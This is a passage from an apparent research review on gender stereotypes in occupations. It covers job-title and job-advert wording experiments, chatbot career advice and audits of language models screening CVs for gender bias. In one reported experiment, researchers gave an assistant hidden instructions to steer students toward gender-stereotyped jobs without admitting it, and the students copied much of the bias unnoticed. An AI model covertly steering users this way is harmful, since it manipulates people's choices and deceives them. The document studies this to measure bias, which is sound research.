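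Women who plan to have children might also choose flexible occupations in advance. Kleven and colleagues cite an estimate that such choices account for only a very small part of the earnings women lose by having children. Lower pay for short hours seems to matter more after a child is born, when it affects a woman's rank and employer more than her original training.

Expected discrimination is hard to distinguish from preference. A woman who would enjoy working as an electrician may avoid the trade because she expects that builders won't hire her or that she will be the only woman on every site. In a survey of career aspirations, she would look uninterested. This is why *What's a woman's job* (2024), a report on European labour markets, describes such decisions as "constrained choices".

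Colleagues and contacts can keep an occupation segregated by gender after the original cause has gone. People often hear about vacancies from friends who do the same work, and many prefer not to be outnumbered by the other gender. Clint Harris (2022), in *Coworker Gender Preferences*, estimated from people's job choices that men prefer occupations that are 60 per cent female and least like those dominated by women, while women prefer female-dominated ones. In a theoretical model by Broso, Gallice and Muratori, too few people break the norm about which jobs suit their gender. For example, a man who becomes a midwife makes it easier for the next man to do so, but he bears the awkwardness himself and has no reason to take the next man's benefit into account.

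### Advice to Stephen and Stephanie

Most of this evidence is observational, so it can't separate the effect of a stereotype from everything else that goes with being a woman or a man. An experiment in *Stephen versus Stephanie* (Lekfuangfu and Lordan, 2026) comes closer. In January 2018, 307 pupils aged 15 and 16 at two English schools read about an imaginary student and gave career advice. The researchers randomly varied the student's name and gender and kept everything else the same (detailed design in the earlier version, Lordan and Lekfuangfu, 2023).

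Pupils advised a student, named either Stephen or Stephanie Williams, who was good at politics, economics and English, wanted to be a lawyer, and had to choose between corporate law at £100,000 and civil rights law at £60,000. They were 11 percentage points more likely to recommend corporate law to Stephen than to Stephanie. Sixty-one per cent justified their advice to Stephen by money or similar rewards, against 44 per cent for Stephanie. The researchers chose law because neither speciality was overwhelmingly male or female (women made up 46 per cent of corporate lawyers), so pupils could not simply be matching the student to the speciality dominated by his or her sex.

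The same pupils then suggested a degree for John or Jennifer Collins, a straight-A student of economics, maths, physics and French. The degrees they suggested for John had roughly 18 to 20 fewer women per 100 men than those they suggested for Jennifer. Pupils were about 8 percentage points more likely to suggest a heavily male degree, one with fewer than 70 women per 100 men, for John than for Jennifer. For science, technology, engineering and maths degrees as a whole, the difference was only 4 percentage points and statistically weak.

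Boys and girls treated the two names alike, but they gave different advice overall. Girls were about 20 points less likely than boys to recommend corporate law to anyone, or 12 points after the researchers allowed for school and parents' jobs. The adviser's gender therefore mattered at least as much as the gender of the person receiving the advice. The difference between boys' and girls' advice could reflect interests, or stereotypes the girls had already applied to themselves.

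This is good evidence that a name alone changes what teenagers recommend. The description of Stephen and Stephanie said they hoped to marry and have two children, so some pupils may have been thinking of a breadwinner and a mother rather than of who suits corporate law. Both schools had above-average results, and the answers had no consequences. Each pupil who read about a girl in one question read about a boy in the other, so the first story may have affected the second answer. Lekfuangfu and Lordan also didn't test whether anyone would follow such advice.

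### The dispute over more equal countries

Stoet and Geary (2018), in *The Gender-Equality Paradox in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics Education*, reported that women tended to be less present among graduates in these subjects (STEM) in countries with more gender equality. Across about 50 countries, the correlation between a general index of gender equality and their measure of women's presence among STEM graduates was −0.47. One might expect the opposite if stereotypes drive segregation. Stoet and Geary suggested that where life is economically secure, young people are freer to follow their strengths and interests, which differ on average between girls and boys.

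Sarah Richardson and colleagues could not reproduce Stoet and Geary's result, and the journal published a correction, because the study did not measure what readers had assumed, the percentage of STEM graduates who were women. Suppose that 10 per cent of women graduates and 30 per cent of men graduates have a STEM degree. Stoet and Geary's measure is 10/(10 + 30), or 25 per cent. But if women are 60 per cent of all graduates, they hold 6 of every 18 STEM degrees, or 33 per cent. Stoet and Geary's measure has a sensible purpose, which is to remove the effect of more women than men going to university. When Richardson and colleagues used the ordinary percentage, they found a weaker relationship, and it did not hold up when they used a different index of equality.

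Breda and colleagues (2020), in *Gender stereotypes can explain the gender-equality paradox*, accepted that fields of study are more segregated by gender in more developed countries, but disputed the reason. They used answers from about 300,000 15-year-olds in 64 countries to estimate how strongly people in each country associated maths with boys. The association was stronger in richer and more equal countries, and it could account for the link between development and segregation.

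A country can have equal laws and many women in parliament and still raise girls who think that maths is for boys. This rules out the strongest reading of the gender-equality paradox, in which segregation persists after stereotypes have gone, but it doesn't show that stereotypes cause the segregation. Breda and colleagues inferred the stereotype from differences between boys' and girls' attitudes to maths, and a real difference in interest would produce similar answers. Comparing a few dozen countries is also unlikely to settle the cause, because they differ in so many other ways.

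### How much could respond to a change in stereotypes

No agreed figure exists for the share of occupational segregation that stereotypes cause, and better data alone would not produce one, because the share depends on which other causes have already been removed. Suppose that 20 of every 100 women would become engineers if nothing deterred them. Stereotypes deter half of them, and long hours deter half of those who remain, so five become engineers. Removing only the stereotypes would raise the number to ten, which closes a third of the shortfall of 15. If employers had already shortened the hours enough that they deterred no one, removing the stereotypes would raise the number from ten to 20, which closes two thirds of the shortfall.

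Researchers also disagree about what counts as a stereotype's effect. If a girl dislikes engines because nobody ever gave her one to take apart, some would call her dislike a matter of interest and others the effect of a stereotype.

The available evidence makes it implausible that stereotypes explain either all or none of who does which job. They have some effect, since changing a name was enough to change the advice given to pupils. If young people followed that advice exactly, the 8-point difference in recommending heavily male degrees would produce a dissimilarity index of 8 per cent, counting only two kinds of degree. The index for American occupations is above 50 per cent. The comparison is rough. Counting more kinds of degree would raise the 8 per cent figure, and teenagers hear such advice from many people over many years but ignore much of it. Still, it suggests that a single source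 of slightly skewed advice could account for only a small part of segregation, even if stereotypes as a whole account for much more.

Any change would also take a long time to show. Few electricians of 45 will retrain as nurses because beliefs have changed, so most of the response would come from people starting work. If careers last 40 years, about a quarter of the workforce is new after ten years. Even if segregation among new workers halved immediately, a segregation index of 50 per cent would fall only to about 44 per cent in that time.

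## Whether gendered job language and AI advice change career choices

A chatbot that makes nearly every nurse in its stories a woman can affect who becomes a nurse only if readers respond to the pattern. Psychologists and economists studied such responses long before people asked chatbots for career advice, mostly by changing the wording of job titles and job adverts. Their experiments give a rough idea of how much gendered text can influence readers, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

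### Children and job titles

In 1984 the psychologist Janet Hyde published an experiment in which children learned about an invented job, "wudgemaker". Some descriptions called the worker "he" throughout, and others used "they", "he or she" or "she". Because the job was invented, the children had little besides the pronoun to go on. Those who got the "he" version thought women less able to do the job than the other children did, according to Vervecken and Hannover's *Yes I Can!* (2015).

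The wording of job titles can affect children's confidence, even when the jobs are real ones they know something about. Vervecken and Hannover gave 591 primary-school pupils who spoke Dutch or German job titles either in the generic masculine, such as *Ingenieure* for engineers, or in a paired form that names both women and men, such as *Ingenieurinnen und Ingenieure*. Pupils who read the paired titles were more confident that they could succeed in traditionally male jobs, a belief that psychologists call self-efficacy.

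Pupils who read paired titles thought the jobs were less difficult, and this accounted statistically for the whole increase in their confidence. Vervecken and Hannover had predicted this because children tend to associate women's work with lower difficulty and lower status. Paired titles may therefore weaken the stereotype that engineers are men by drawing on another stereotype, that women's jobs are easier.

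Paired job titles seem to raise girls' confidence in traditionally male jobs fairly reliably. In three experiments with 809 pupils, *Changing (S)Expectations* (Vervecken, Hannover and Wolter, 2013) found that paired titles led children to associate male-dominated jobs more strongly with women. *Effects of Gender-Fair Language on the Cognitive Representation of Women* (Lenhart and Heckel, 2025) repeated the test with 218 Bavarian pupils aged 8 to 11, and the girls' confidence rose again. It also describes a French experiment from 2005 with the same result for girls aged 14 and 15. Boys' confidence in traditionally male jobs rose in Vervecken and Hannover's German experiment, but neither the French nor the Bavarian study found a significant effect on boys.

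All of these pupils were answering questionnaires, and a girl who gives herself a higher score for "engineer" may forget about it within hours. She will also read thousands of other job titles as she grows up, and the experiments don't show whether the effects add up or fade. Early confidence could still matter in Germany, where children typically choose a type of secondary school after the fourth grade.

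### Wording in job adverts

English has few gendered job titles, but the wording of a job advert can still reflect gender stereotypes. In a 2011 study, Danielle Gaucher, Justin Friesen and Aaron Kay wrote adverts with either more stereotypically masculine words or more stereotypically feminine ones. Participants who read the masculine versions pictured more men in the job, and women found those jobs less appealing. Women's sense of whether they would belong there, rather than their view of their own skills, explained the difference in appeal.

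Companies now sell software that removes such words from adverts. In *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process* (2023), Emilio Castilla and Hye Jin Rho tested whether this is worth doing. According to MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior*, they scored nearly 300,000 postings on a North American recruiting platform by how masculine or feminine the wording was. More than 485,000 jobseekers viewed the postings and sent over 590,000 enquiries to recruiters. Women were more likely to respond to feminine wording, but the difference was tiny and was statistically significant only because the researchers had so much data.

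Castilla and Rho didn't decide who saw which wording in that study, so other differences between the jobs could have influenced the result. Any differences their controls missed would probably have exaggerated the effect of the wording, because masculine wording is more common in adverts for male-dominated jobs, which fewer women apply for anyway. They also ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks, in which they varied the wording of a single advert. The effect was again too small to matter in practice.

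The two sets of results are compatible because Gaucher and colleagues measured reactions to adverts, while Castilla and Rho measured what jobseekers did. A woman can find an advert slightly off-putting and still respond because she needs a job and the salary is good.

Spanish job adverts traditionally use the masculine form for everyone, as in *ingeniero* (engineer). In an experiment reported in *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments* (Del Carpio and Fujiwara, 2023), staff at Get on Board, a Latin American job board for the technology sector, rewrote a random half of about 2,500 adverts in gender-neutral language, for instance using *ingeniera/o*. The estimated average effect on women's share of applicants was −0.1 percentage points, and the margin of error rules out a rise of more than about 1.3 points.

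Rewriting adverts in gender-neutral language raised women's share of applicants by 3.7 percentage points, from a base of about 15 per cent, when only about a fifth of similar adverts posted within three days were also gender-neutral. The effect was smaller and indistinguishable from zero when more of those adverts were gender-neutral.

Del Carpio and Fujiwara think that women treat the wording as information about the employer. In a second experiment, women who had trained for technology jobs believed that firms with gender-neutral adverts employed more women and offered a better work-life balance. The wording didn't change whether they thought they met the job's requirements. Applicants can use the form *ingeniera/o* to distinguish between employers if only a few firms write it, but not once every firm does. The women also reacted much more strongly when they had just seen an advert with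 the other kind of wording.

Surveys tend to find larger effects of gendered job language than studies of job boards do. In *What Job Would You Apply To?*, an experiment with 5,679 people in five Latin American countries, participants compared pairs of adverts for the same job. Inclusive wording raised women's stated interest in male-dominated occupations. Surveys may find larger effects because wording is hard to miss when two adverts differ only in their language, and because stating interest takes less effort than applying.

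In *The Gender of Opportunity*, Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026) randomly gave 1,898 adverts on a German job board either a masculine title such as *Entwickler* (developer) or the inclusive form *Entwickler:in*. The inclusive title had no significant effect across all the adverts. In business and management, however, it brought in about 2.4 more applications from women per advert, an increase of roughly 50 per cent, and men applied as often as before. It had no significant effect in marketing and sales or in IT.

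Gorny and colleagues argue that the title works where women are unsure what to expect. In their view, women already expect to be welcome in marketing, and would not take three extra characters as evidence that an IT firm has changed. This is plausible, but the researchers did not predict which category would show an effect, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for business and management runs from almost no extra applications to nearly five. With three categories tested, one result of that strength could easily be due to chance.

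### Adverts that ask for a man or a woman

Some job adverts state a gender preference explicitly. Until 2019, employers on a job board in the Chinese city of Xiamen could choose "male", "female" or no preference from a menu, and jobseekers saw the choice. On 1 March 2019, officials had the board remove this field from every advert overnight, without warning. In *What Happens When Employers Can No Longer Discriminate in Job Ads?*, Kuhn and Shen (2023) compared the same adverts before and after the change.

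Women's share of callbacks, in which an employer contacts an applicant, rose by 61 per cent in jobs that had requested men, and men's share rose by 146 per cent in jobs that had requested women. These increases are large partly because the shares started low. Figures in the 2021 working paper imply that women's share rose from about 5 to 8 per cent and men's from about 7 to 17 per cent. If both groups of jobs had the same number of callbacks, the dissimilarity index between them would have fallen from about 88 to 76 per cent.

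That is a considerable change from removing one word, but it had limits. Only about a quarter of the adverts had requested a gender. The jobs that became more mixed were mostly low-paid, and some of the most segregated ones, such as drivers, electricians and nurses, barely changed. A man still needs training to become a nurse, even if adverts stop asking for women. The effect on training might take years to appear, but Kuhn and Shen followed the adverts for about six months after the change.

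Card, Colella and Lalive (2025), in *Gender Preferences in Job Vacancies and Workplace Gender Diversity*, provide evidence on who got the job in Austria. In 2005 the Ombud for Equal Treatment, an official equality adviser, ran a campaign to tell employers and newspapers that stating a preferred gender in a job advert was illegal. They report that over 40 per cent of vacancies on the largest job board stated one before the campaign, and that the rate fell below 5 per cent within a year.

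The preferences had disappeared, so the researchers used earlier adverts to predict which later ones would have contained them. In the 2023 working paper, women's share of hires rose by 2.3 percentage points in jobs with a predicted preference for men, and men's share rose by 3.7 percentage points in jobs with a predicted preference for women. Some predictions were wrong, which makes these estimates too small, and Card and colleagues estimate that the true effects were roughly twice as large. Before the campaign, people of the preferred gender filled over 90 per cent of vacancies with a stated preference. Even with the doubled effect, men would have filled about 85 per cent or more of the jobs for which employers preferred men.

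Firms that had stated preferences survived, grew and paid much as before. The campaign also unintentionally made some occupations less mixed. A few employers, such as an engineering firm that wanted more women, had asked for the less common gender. Without the request, they hired more people of the usual gender.

### Why a request differs from a hint

Card and colleagues use a simple model of the decision to apply. A jobseeker applies if

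$$\lambda > \tau$$

where $\lambda$ is her own estimate of the chance of getting the job, and $\tau$ is the lowest chance that makes an application worth the trouble. Take a woman whose $\tau$ is 4 per cent and who gives herself a 10 per cent chance of a warehouse job. If the advert asks for a man, she might lower her estimate to 1 per cent and move on. If it asks for somebody "determined", she might lower it to 9 per cent, and she still applies. A subtle cue changes the behaviour only of people who were already close to the threshold.

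Women are right to take it seriously when a job advert asks for a man. Kuhn, Shen and Zhang, in *Gender-Targeted Job Ads in the Recruitment Process*, found that when jobs in China requested a gender, 19 out of 20 callbacks went to applicants of that gender. Comparing adverts for the same job title at the same firm, they estimated that a request for men cut women's share of applicants by 15 percentage points. Gender-neutral Spanish had an average effect of about zero on that share.

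Removing gender requests from job ads would have changed nothing if employers had kept rejecting applicants of the gender they hadn't requested. In China, employers treated the new applicants surprisingly well, and Kuhn and Shen conclude that many requests had reflected weak preferences or outdated stereotypes. A manager who requests men out of habit may never see the applications from women that would change his mind.

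If women treat the wording of a job advert as a signal about the employer, the masculine default in translation software probably has little effect on who applies. Spanish employers already write *ingeniero*, so translating "engineer" that way gives applicants no new information. The exceptions, where the software chooses a feminine word, could matter more. A reader may take *ingeniero* to include women, but *enfermera* (female nurse) doesn't normally include men, so an advert translated as "we are looking for an *enfermera*" reads like a request for a woman, even if nobody at the hospital intended that.

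The argument doesn't cover how language influences people who aren't looking for a job. The wudgemaker experiment suggests that pronouns can shape children's ideas about who does which jobs, and children form those ideas without estimating their chances of being hired.

### Comparisons between languages

If language shapes such ideas over a lifetime, people who speak more stereotyped languages should hold stronger stereotypes. Molly Lewis and Gary Lupyan (2020) tested this in 25 languages. They used word embeddings to measure how strongly each language associated men with careers and women with family, and compared the results with the Implicit Association Test scores of more than 650,000 people. Speakers of languages with a stronger association tended to show a stronger association themselves.

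The correlation can't show that the language came first. People who think a woman's place is at home will express that view in their writing, and their children will learn it from parents, schools and television as well as from language. The 25 languages are also not fully independent cases, because related languages and neighbouring countries share much of their history. The test measures people's associations rather than their career choices.

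Lewis and Lupyan also found that the association was stronger in languages with more gender-specific job titles, such as "waiter" and "waitress". This seems to conflict with the classroom experiments, where paired titles, which use such words, made girls more confident. Perhaps naming both genders together has a different effect from having to pick one each time, but a comparison of whole languages can't separate the two effects.

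Del Carpio and Fujiwara cite a similar correlation for employment, in which women who speak languages with grammatical gender are less likely to be in the labour force. This correlation has the same weakness, and it is more about whether women work at all than which jobs they do.

### What chatbots recommend

Unlike a job title, a chatbot can tell a particular person what to become. Due, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT in English, Danish, Catalan and Hindi what a child with a typical girl's or boy's name could become. The share of suggestions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics differed considerably between girls' and boys' names. Those models are now old, but newer ones can still give gendered advice.

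In *LLMs Amplify Gendered Empathy Stereotypes and Influence Major and Career Recommendations*, Dai, Ma and Wu (2026) first asked human participants and six leading models to read short descriptions of behaviour and say whether the main character was more likely a man or a woman. In one description, the character tries to comfort someone who is crying. For descriptions of helpful behaviour like this in English, the models chose "woman" 43 percentage points more often than the human participants did. In Chinese, the difference was about 28 points.

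Dai and colleagues then had models advise a pupil who wrote "I am a high school male student", "female student" or just "student" and felt unsure about the future. The models ranked 16 degree subjects or 16 jobs from most to least recommended. Half the options in each list called for a lot of empathy (such as nurse, social worker and doctor) and half called for less (such as electrician, mathematician and accountant). The table gives the regression results as odds ratios. A value of 5 means the odds of a high ranking were five times as great for a high-empathy option as for a low-empathy one, and a value below 1 means the low-empathy options tended to rank higher.

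| List and language | Gender not stated | Girl | Boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects, English | 14 | 23 | 1.4 |
| Jobs, English | 5.3 | 15 | 0.4 |
| Subjects, Chinese | 2.1 | 14 | 0.5 |
| Jobs, Chinese | 2.1 | 12 | 0.5 |

Girls and boys got very different advice in both languages. In English, most of the difference came from the advice given to boys. Pupils who didn't state a gender got advice much closer to a girl's than to a boy's, and saying "male" moved the recommendations sharply away from caring work. Looking only for harm to girls would miss most of this effect. Steering boys away from caring work would also contribute to segregation, since nursing can't become more mixed unless more men enter it.

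The pupil in the test mentioned no favourite subjects, grades or hobbies, so gender was the only personal detail that could change the ranking. A good careers adviser would ask what the pupil enjoys before ranking options. The high-empathy options included medicine and veterinary medicine, so steering girls towards them doesn't necessarily steer them away from demanding or prestigious careers.

Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, tested GPT-5 with descriptions of 24 invented Italian graduates under 35, half of them women. Each description gave the graduate's age, broad field and level of experience. In August and September 2025, they asked the model three times per graduate for an ideal job, an industry and three adjectives. Neither the jobs nor the industries differed significantly between women and men.

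The adjectives differed by gender. GPT-5 used relational or emotional adjectives such as "empathetic" 27 times for women and 11 times for men, and leadership adjectives such as "ambitious" 13 times for women and 25 times for men. A woman and a man could get the same job suggestion with different explanations of why it suited them. If they copied those words into their applications, employers would see the woman described as supportive and the man as ambitious.

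With only 36 answers for each gender, the sample is too small to establish that GPT-5's job suggestions were free of bias. Five women and one man got suggestions in human resources, while three women and six men got suggestions in operations, technical work and manufacturing. These differences follow the stereotype, but chance could easily produce them. The result for adjectives is stronger, though the test treats three answers about the same graduate as unrelated, which makes any difference look more certain than it is.

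Dai and colleagues' results and those of Ullasci and colleagues may not conflict. Gender adds little useful information when a model's input already includes several years of technical experience, but an undecided 16-year-old has no such experience to include. If that explains the difference, stereotyped advice should be most common for teenagers who haven't yet formed plans, and they may also be the people most open to it. But the two studies used different models, languages and lists, so other explanations are possible.

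### What stereotyped output does to its users

In the Stephen and Stephanie experiment, English pupils gave different career advice when only the name changed. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI assistant can also change such advice. At a university in Dhaka, 123 students, most of them close to graduating, each read a short biography of an imaginary student and wrote a career plan for them. The biographies came in pairs that were identical except for the name and pronouns.

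The researchers randomly assigned participants to write without AI, with a neutral assistant or with a biased one. Both assistants used Llama 3.3. Hidden instructions told the neutral assistant to go by experience and skills. They told the biased one to suggest typically male jobs for men and typically female jobs for women without admitting it. Participants had to send the assistant at least three messages, but they wrote the final text themselves.

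An essay counted as stereotyped if it recommended that a man take a job in which men hold more than 60 per cent of American posts, or that a woman take one in which women do. Of the essays by students with the biased assistant, 71.4 per cent were stereotyped, compared with 45.0 per cent for students without AI and 39.0 per cent for students with the neutral assistant. The gap between the biased assistant and no AI is 26 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 47 points. The gap between the neutral assistant and no AI could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that a neutral assistant makes essays less stereotyped.

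Hossain and colleagues also had both assistants write essays by themselves, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the bias the students passed on:

| Assistant | Women sent to typically female jobs: AI alone | The same: students' essays | Men sent to typically male jobs: AI alone | The same: students' essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3% | 15% | 68% | 62% |
| Biased | 94% | 70% | 55% | 74% |

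For women, the hidden instructions raised the figure by 91 points in the AI's own essays and by 55 points in the students' essays, so about 60 per cent of the shift carried over. Each figure for men is based on about 20 essays, and there is no clear effect. The neutral assistant still suggested typically male jobs to most women as well as most men.

The biased assistant also changed how students described women. Without AI, 63 per cent of the sentences in essays about women stressed achievement or independence, according to an automatic classifier. With the biased assistant, 48 per cent did, but essays about men hardly changed. None of the 42 students who used the biased assistant reported anything unusual about its suggestions, and they rated its influence on them no higher than users of the neutral assistant did.

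This is direct evidence that people repeat stereotyped career suggestions from a chatbot without noticing. But researchers had planted an extreme bias. The assistant sent 94 per cent of women to typically female jobs, which is very different from how GPT-5 behaved in the Italian test. If people always passed on 60 per cent of a shift in a chatbot's suggestions, making its suggestions for women 10 percentage points more stereotyped would make people's essays 6 points more stereotyped. The true figure could be higher or lower, since a mild bias is harder to spot but also gives people less to copy.

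The students were also advising a fictional person, for bonus marks in a course. People probably accept a suggestion more readily when it won't affect their own lives. A student who doesn't want to be a nurse may well recommend nursing for "Sarah", but an assistant is unlikely to persuade her to choose it herself.

Studies of other writing tasks have had mixed results. Hossain and colleagues describe a 2023 German experiment in which AI help with peer reviews had no measurable effect on gender bias in students' writing, but the AI's suggestions contained no measurable bias that the students could have picked up. They also cite a 2026 study of predictive text, in which people's stories stayed stereotyped even when the software suggested words that went against the stereotype. People may more readily accept suggestions that fit their existing beliefs. If so, suggestions that counter a stereotype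 would reduce bias less than equally strong stereotyped suggestions increase it.

Pictures can influence hiring judgements too. Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio (2022) showed Americans image-search results for jobs that few people would recognise, such as peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Some participants saw results in which about nine in ten pictures showed men, and others saw results in which about half did. Those who saw the balanced results were more likely to think of the worker as a woman and to choose a woman for the job.

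Vlasceanu and Amodio chose obscure jobs so that participants would have few existing beliefs about them, much as Hyde had invented the wudgemaker. This makes an effect easier to detect, but it is harder to estimate how large the effect would be for nurses or carpenters, about whom people already have many beliefs. Guilbeault and colleagues' image-search experiment used ordinary occupations and found a small effect on guessed ages. The participants in Vlasceanu and Amodio's experiment also were not filling a real vacancy, so they had nothing to lose by choosing badly.

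### From advice to real decisions

Dai and colleagues examined only what models recommend, as did Ullasci and colleagues. Hossain and colleagues examined what people write after using a model, but didn't track which jobs those people applied for. None of the three studies is a trial of real choices, which would be needed to decide between the entrenchment and reflection views.

AI can change what real applicants do, though the clearest example concerns AI assessment of applications rather than stereotyped advice. Marginal Revolution's *Might AI boost gender diversity?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a paper on two field experiments in recruitment for technology jobs. The gap between the shares of women and men who completed their applications was smaller when AI was going to assess them. Survey answers suggested that women expected less bias from AI than from human evaluators. In that case,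 women's belief about the software, whether or not it was correct, led more of them to complete applications in a male-dominated field.

A trial of chatbot career advice would have to be large. If 10 per cent of girls who used a neutral chatbot went on to choose engineering, and a stereotyped one cut this to 8 per cent, a fifth fewer women would start out as engineers across a whole country. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 3,200 girls in each group and would have to follow them until they chose a career. In a trial the size of the one in Dhaka, with around 20 girls in each group, we would expect two girls in one group and one or two in the other to choose engineering.

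## Whether language models favour men or women when they screen résumés

A recruiter with 400 applications for one job can use a language model to score every CV, then read only the top 20. Unlike a pupil who gets career advice from a chatbot, the other 380 applicants can't ignore the model's output, and most will never learn that software scored them. Researchers have tested many models with invented or altered applications. Some studies found that models favour men, but more found that they favour women. A large study from November 2026 found almost no difference on average, but clear differences within particular jobs.

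### How a counterfactual audit works

Most of these tests are counterfactual audits, in which researchers change only the gender signal in an application and compare the system's decisions. Economists had long tested human employers in the same way, by sending them matching applications under different names. With a language model, an audit has five steps:

1. The researchers collect job adverts and CVs, which may be real, invented or written by a model.
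2. They make two versions of each CV that differ only in the gender signal, such as the name "Emily Baker" or "Thomas Baker", or a line that states the applicant's gender.
3. They give both versions to the model with the same instructions and ask for a score, a yes or no, or a choice between the two.
4. They repeat this with many CVs, names and jobs, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.
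5. They compare the results for women and men.

When the model gives scores, the result is the average difference within the pairs:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i^{W}-s_i^{M}\right)$$

Here $s_i^W$ is the score of CV $i$ with a woman's name and $s_i^M$ is its score with a man's. Suppose three CVs score 61, 75 and 86 with a woman's name, and 62, 75 and 88 with a man's. The differences are −1, 0 and −2, so $\Delta$ is −1. The third CV is much stronger than the first, but the subtraction removes the effect of everything the two versions of each CV share.

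If the researchers have enough pairs of CVs to rule out chance, the gender signal must have caused the gap. But real women's and men's CVs differ in more than the name. Suppose a model takes five points off any CV with a two-year career break. More women than men take such breaks to look after children, so the model would lower women's average score. The measured gap would still be zero, because both versions of each CV in the audit contain the same break.

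### Audits in which men did better

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested a screening method that measures how similar each CV is to the job advert, instead of asking a model to assess the CVs. An embedding model turns the advert and each CV into lists of numbers, much as older methods did with single words. The software then ranks the CVs by the cosine between their lists and the advert's. An employer could use such a search to pick a few dozen candidates from a database of thousands.

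The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) describes a study in which researchers put 120 first names typical of white or Black women and men on more than 500 real CVs, then used three embedding models to rank the CVs for nine occupations. The researchers' Brookings article, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, reports that men's names did significantly better in 51.9 per cent of the tests (14 of 27, one for each model and occupation) and women's names in 11.1 per cent (three). The other ten tests showed no significant difference between men's and women's names. Black men's names fared worst of the four groups.

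These percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants, so they don't mean that women got 11 per cent of the places. A test in which men's names had a small but statistically significant lead counts the same as one in which they had a large lead.

A name can also change the cosine for reasons unrelated to gender. Wilson and Caliskan found that document length and how often the names appear in written text affected which résumés the software selected. Developers train embedding models to match texts rather than to answer questions helpfully, so this audit can't show how a chatbot would judge the same résumés.

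Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) used 332,044 Indian job adverts to ask several medium-sized open models whether a man or an equally qualified woman should get the interview. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. But the share of callbacks that went to women ranged from 1.4 per cent in one model to 87.3 per cent in another, so an employer's choice of model could matter more than anything in the advert.

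Despite these differences, the models' recommendations followed traditional stereotypes. Women got fewer callbacks in male-dominated occupations and more in occupations that people associate with women. Stereotyping fell when researchers prompted the models to answer as a less agreeable person.

The result is less relevant to recruitment than the number of adverts suggests. The models had no CVs and had to choose between a man and a woman based only on the job and the candidates' genders. That is close to asking whether something is a man's job or a woman's job, and a model that gives a stereotyped answer might still give gender little weight when it has a two-page CV to assess.

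### Audits in which women did better

Jiafu An and colleagues created about 361,000 CVs with random combinations of experience, education and skills, and had five models score them from 0 to 100. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), they report that women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, but Black men scored lower than white men. The differences were small and, with a fixed pass mark, would change an applicant's chance of passing by roughly one to three percentage points.

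*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district. The models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. This largely held when the researchers changed the task description and which parts of the application the models saw.

Using applications from one real employer makes the test more realistic but restricts it to one kind of job, teaching. Women hold most teaching jobs in American schools, so a model that favours women in every job would give the same result as one that favours them only in female-dominated jobs.

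In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job advert and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better. He then swapped the names and asked again. A model that ignored names would pick the same CV both times, once under each name, so it would choose the woman exactly half the time. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9 per cent of the time.

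*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) covers the widest range of jobs, testing 29 models across 177 occupations. Wang and colleagues found that models selected women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men, so a model that selects 30 of every 100 men would select about 34 of every 100 women. They also found an advantage for Black candidates over white ones, which conflicts with An's result for Black men.

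Gaebler and colleagues, who studied finished models, suspected that post-training had produced the preference for women. In support of this, Wang and colleagues measured a roughly fivefold increase in women's advantage after post-training. But most of the raw models in *Monocultural Biases* already leaned towards women, which suggests that post-training is only part of the cause.

Raw models are hard to compare with post-trained ones because researchers have to turn the hiring decision into a passage for the raw model to complete, and the way they do so may affect the gap they find. Post-training probably increases the preference for women in many models, but nobody has shown which part of post-training is responsible.

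The preference is also not universal. Two of the 13 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* showed no measurable gap.

### Opposite penalties that cancel out

An average over many jobs can hide what a model does in each one. Kenza Elass and colleagues at Bocconi University in Milan looked for differences between jobs in *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. They tested how six models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek 3.2 and Mistral Large 3) wrote CVs, scored them and recommended pay. The models wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations in the American labour market, or 60 per model for each occupation. The researchers randomly varied the applicant's gender in the prompts.

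Women scored about 2.7 per cent lower than men in jobs where women hold less than 10 per cent of posts, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80 per cent, according to Antipov (2026) in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, an article on a Russian technology news site. Across all the jobs, the gap was close to zero.

Two invented jobs show how this happens:

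| Job | Women's share of workers | Men's average score | Women's average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 10% | 81 | 79 | −2 |
| Secretary | 90% | 79 | 81 | +2 |
| Both jobs | 50% | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The model treats women and men differently in both jobs, but an auditor who looked only at the bottom row would call it fair. In *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), SMC España's collection of outside experts' reactions, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School likewise says that a system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation.

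The bottom row gives both jobs equal weight, but weighting them by the number of applicants doesn't reveal the problem either. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply in the same proportions as women and men already hold these jobs, so that 90 women and ten men apply to be secretaries, and 90 men and ten women apply to be mechanics. Both groups then average 80.8 points. Most applicants of each gender get the higher score, while the lower one goes to the ten women and ten men whose success would reduce occupational segregation, because they are trying to enter a job dominated by the other gender.

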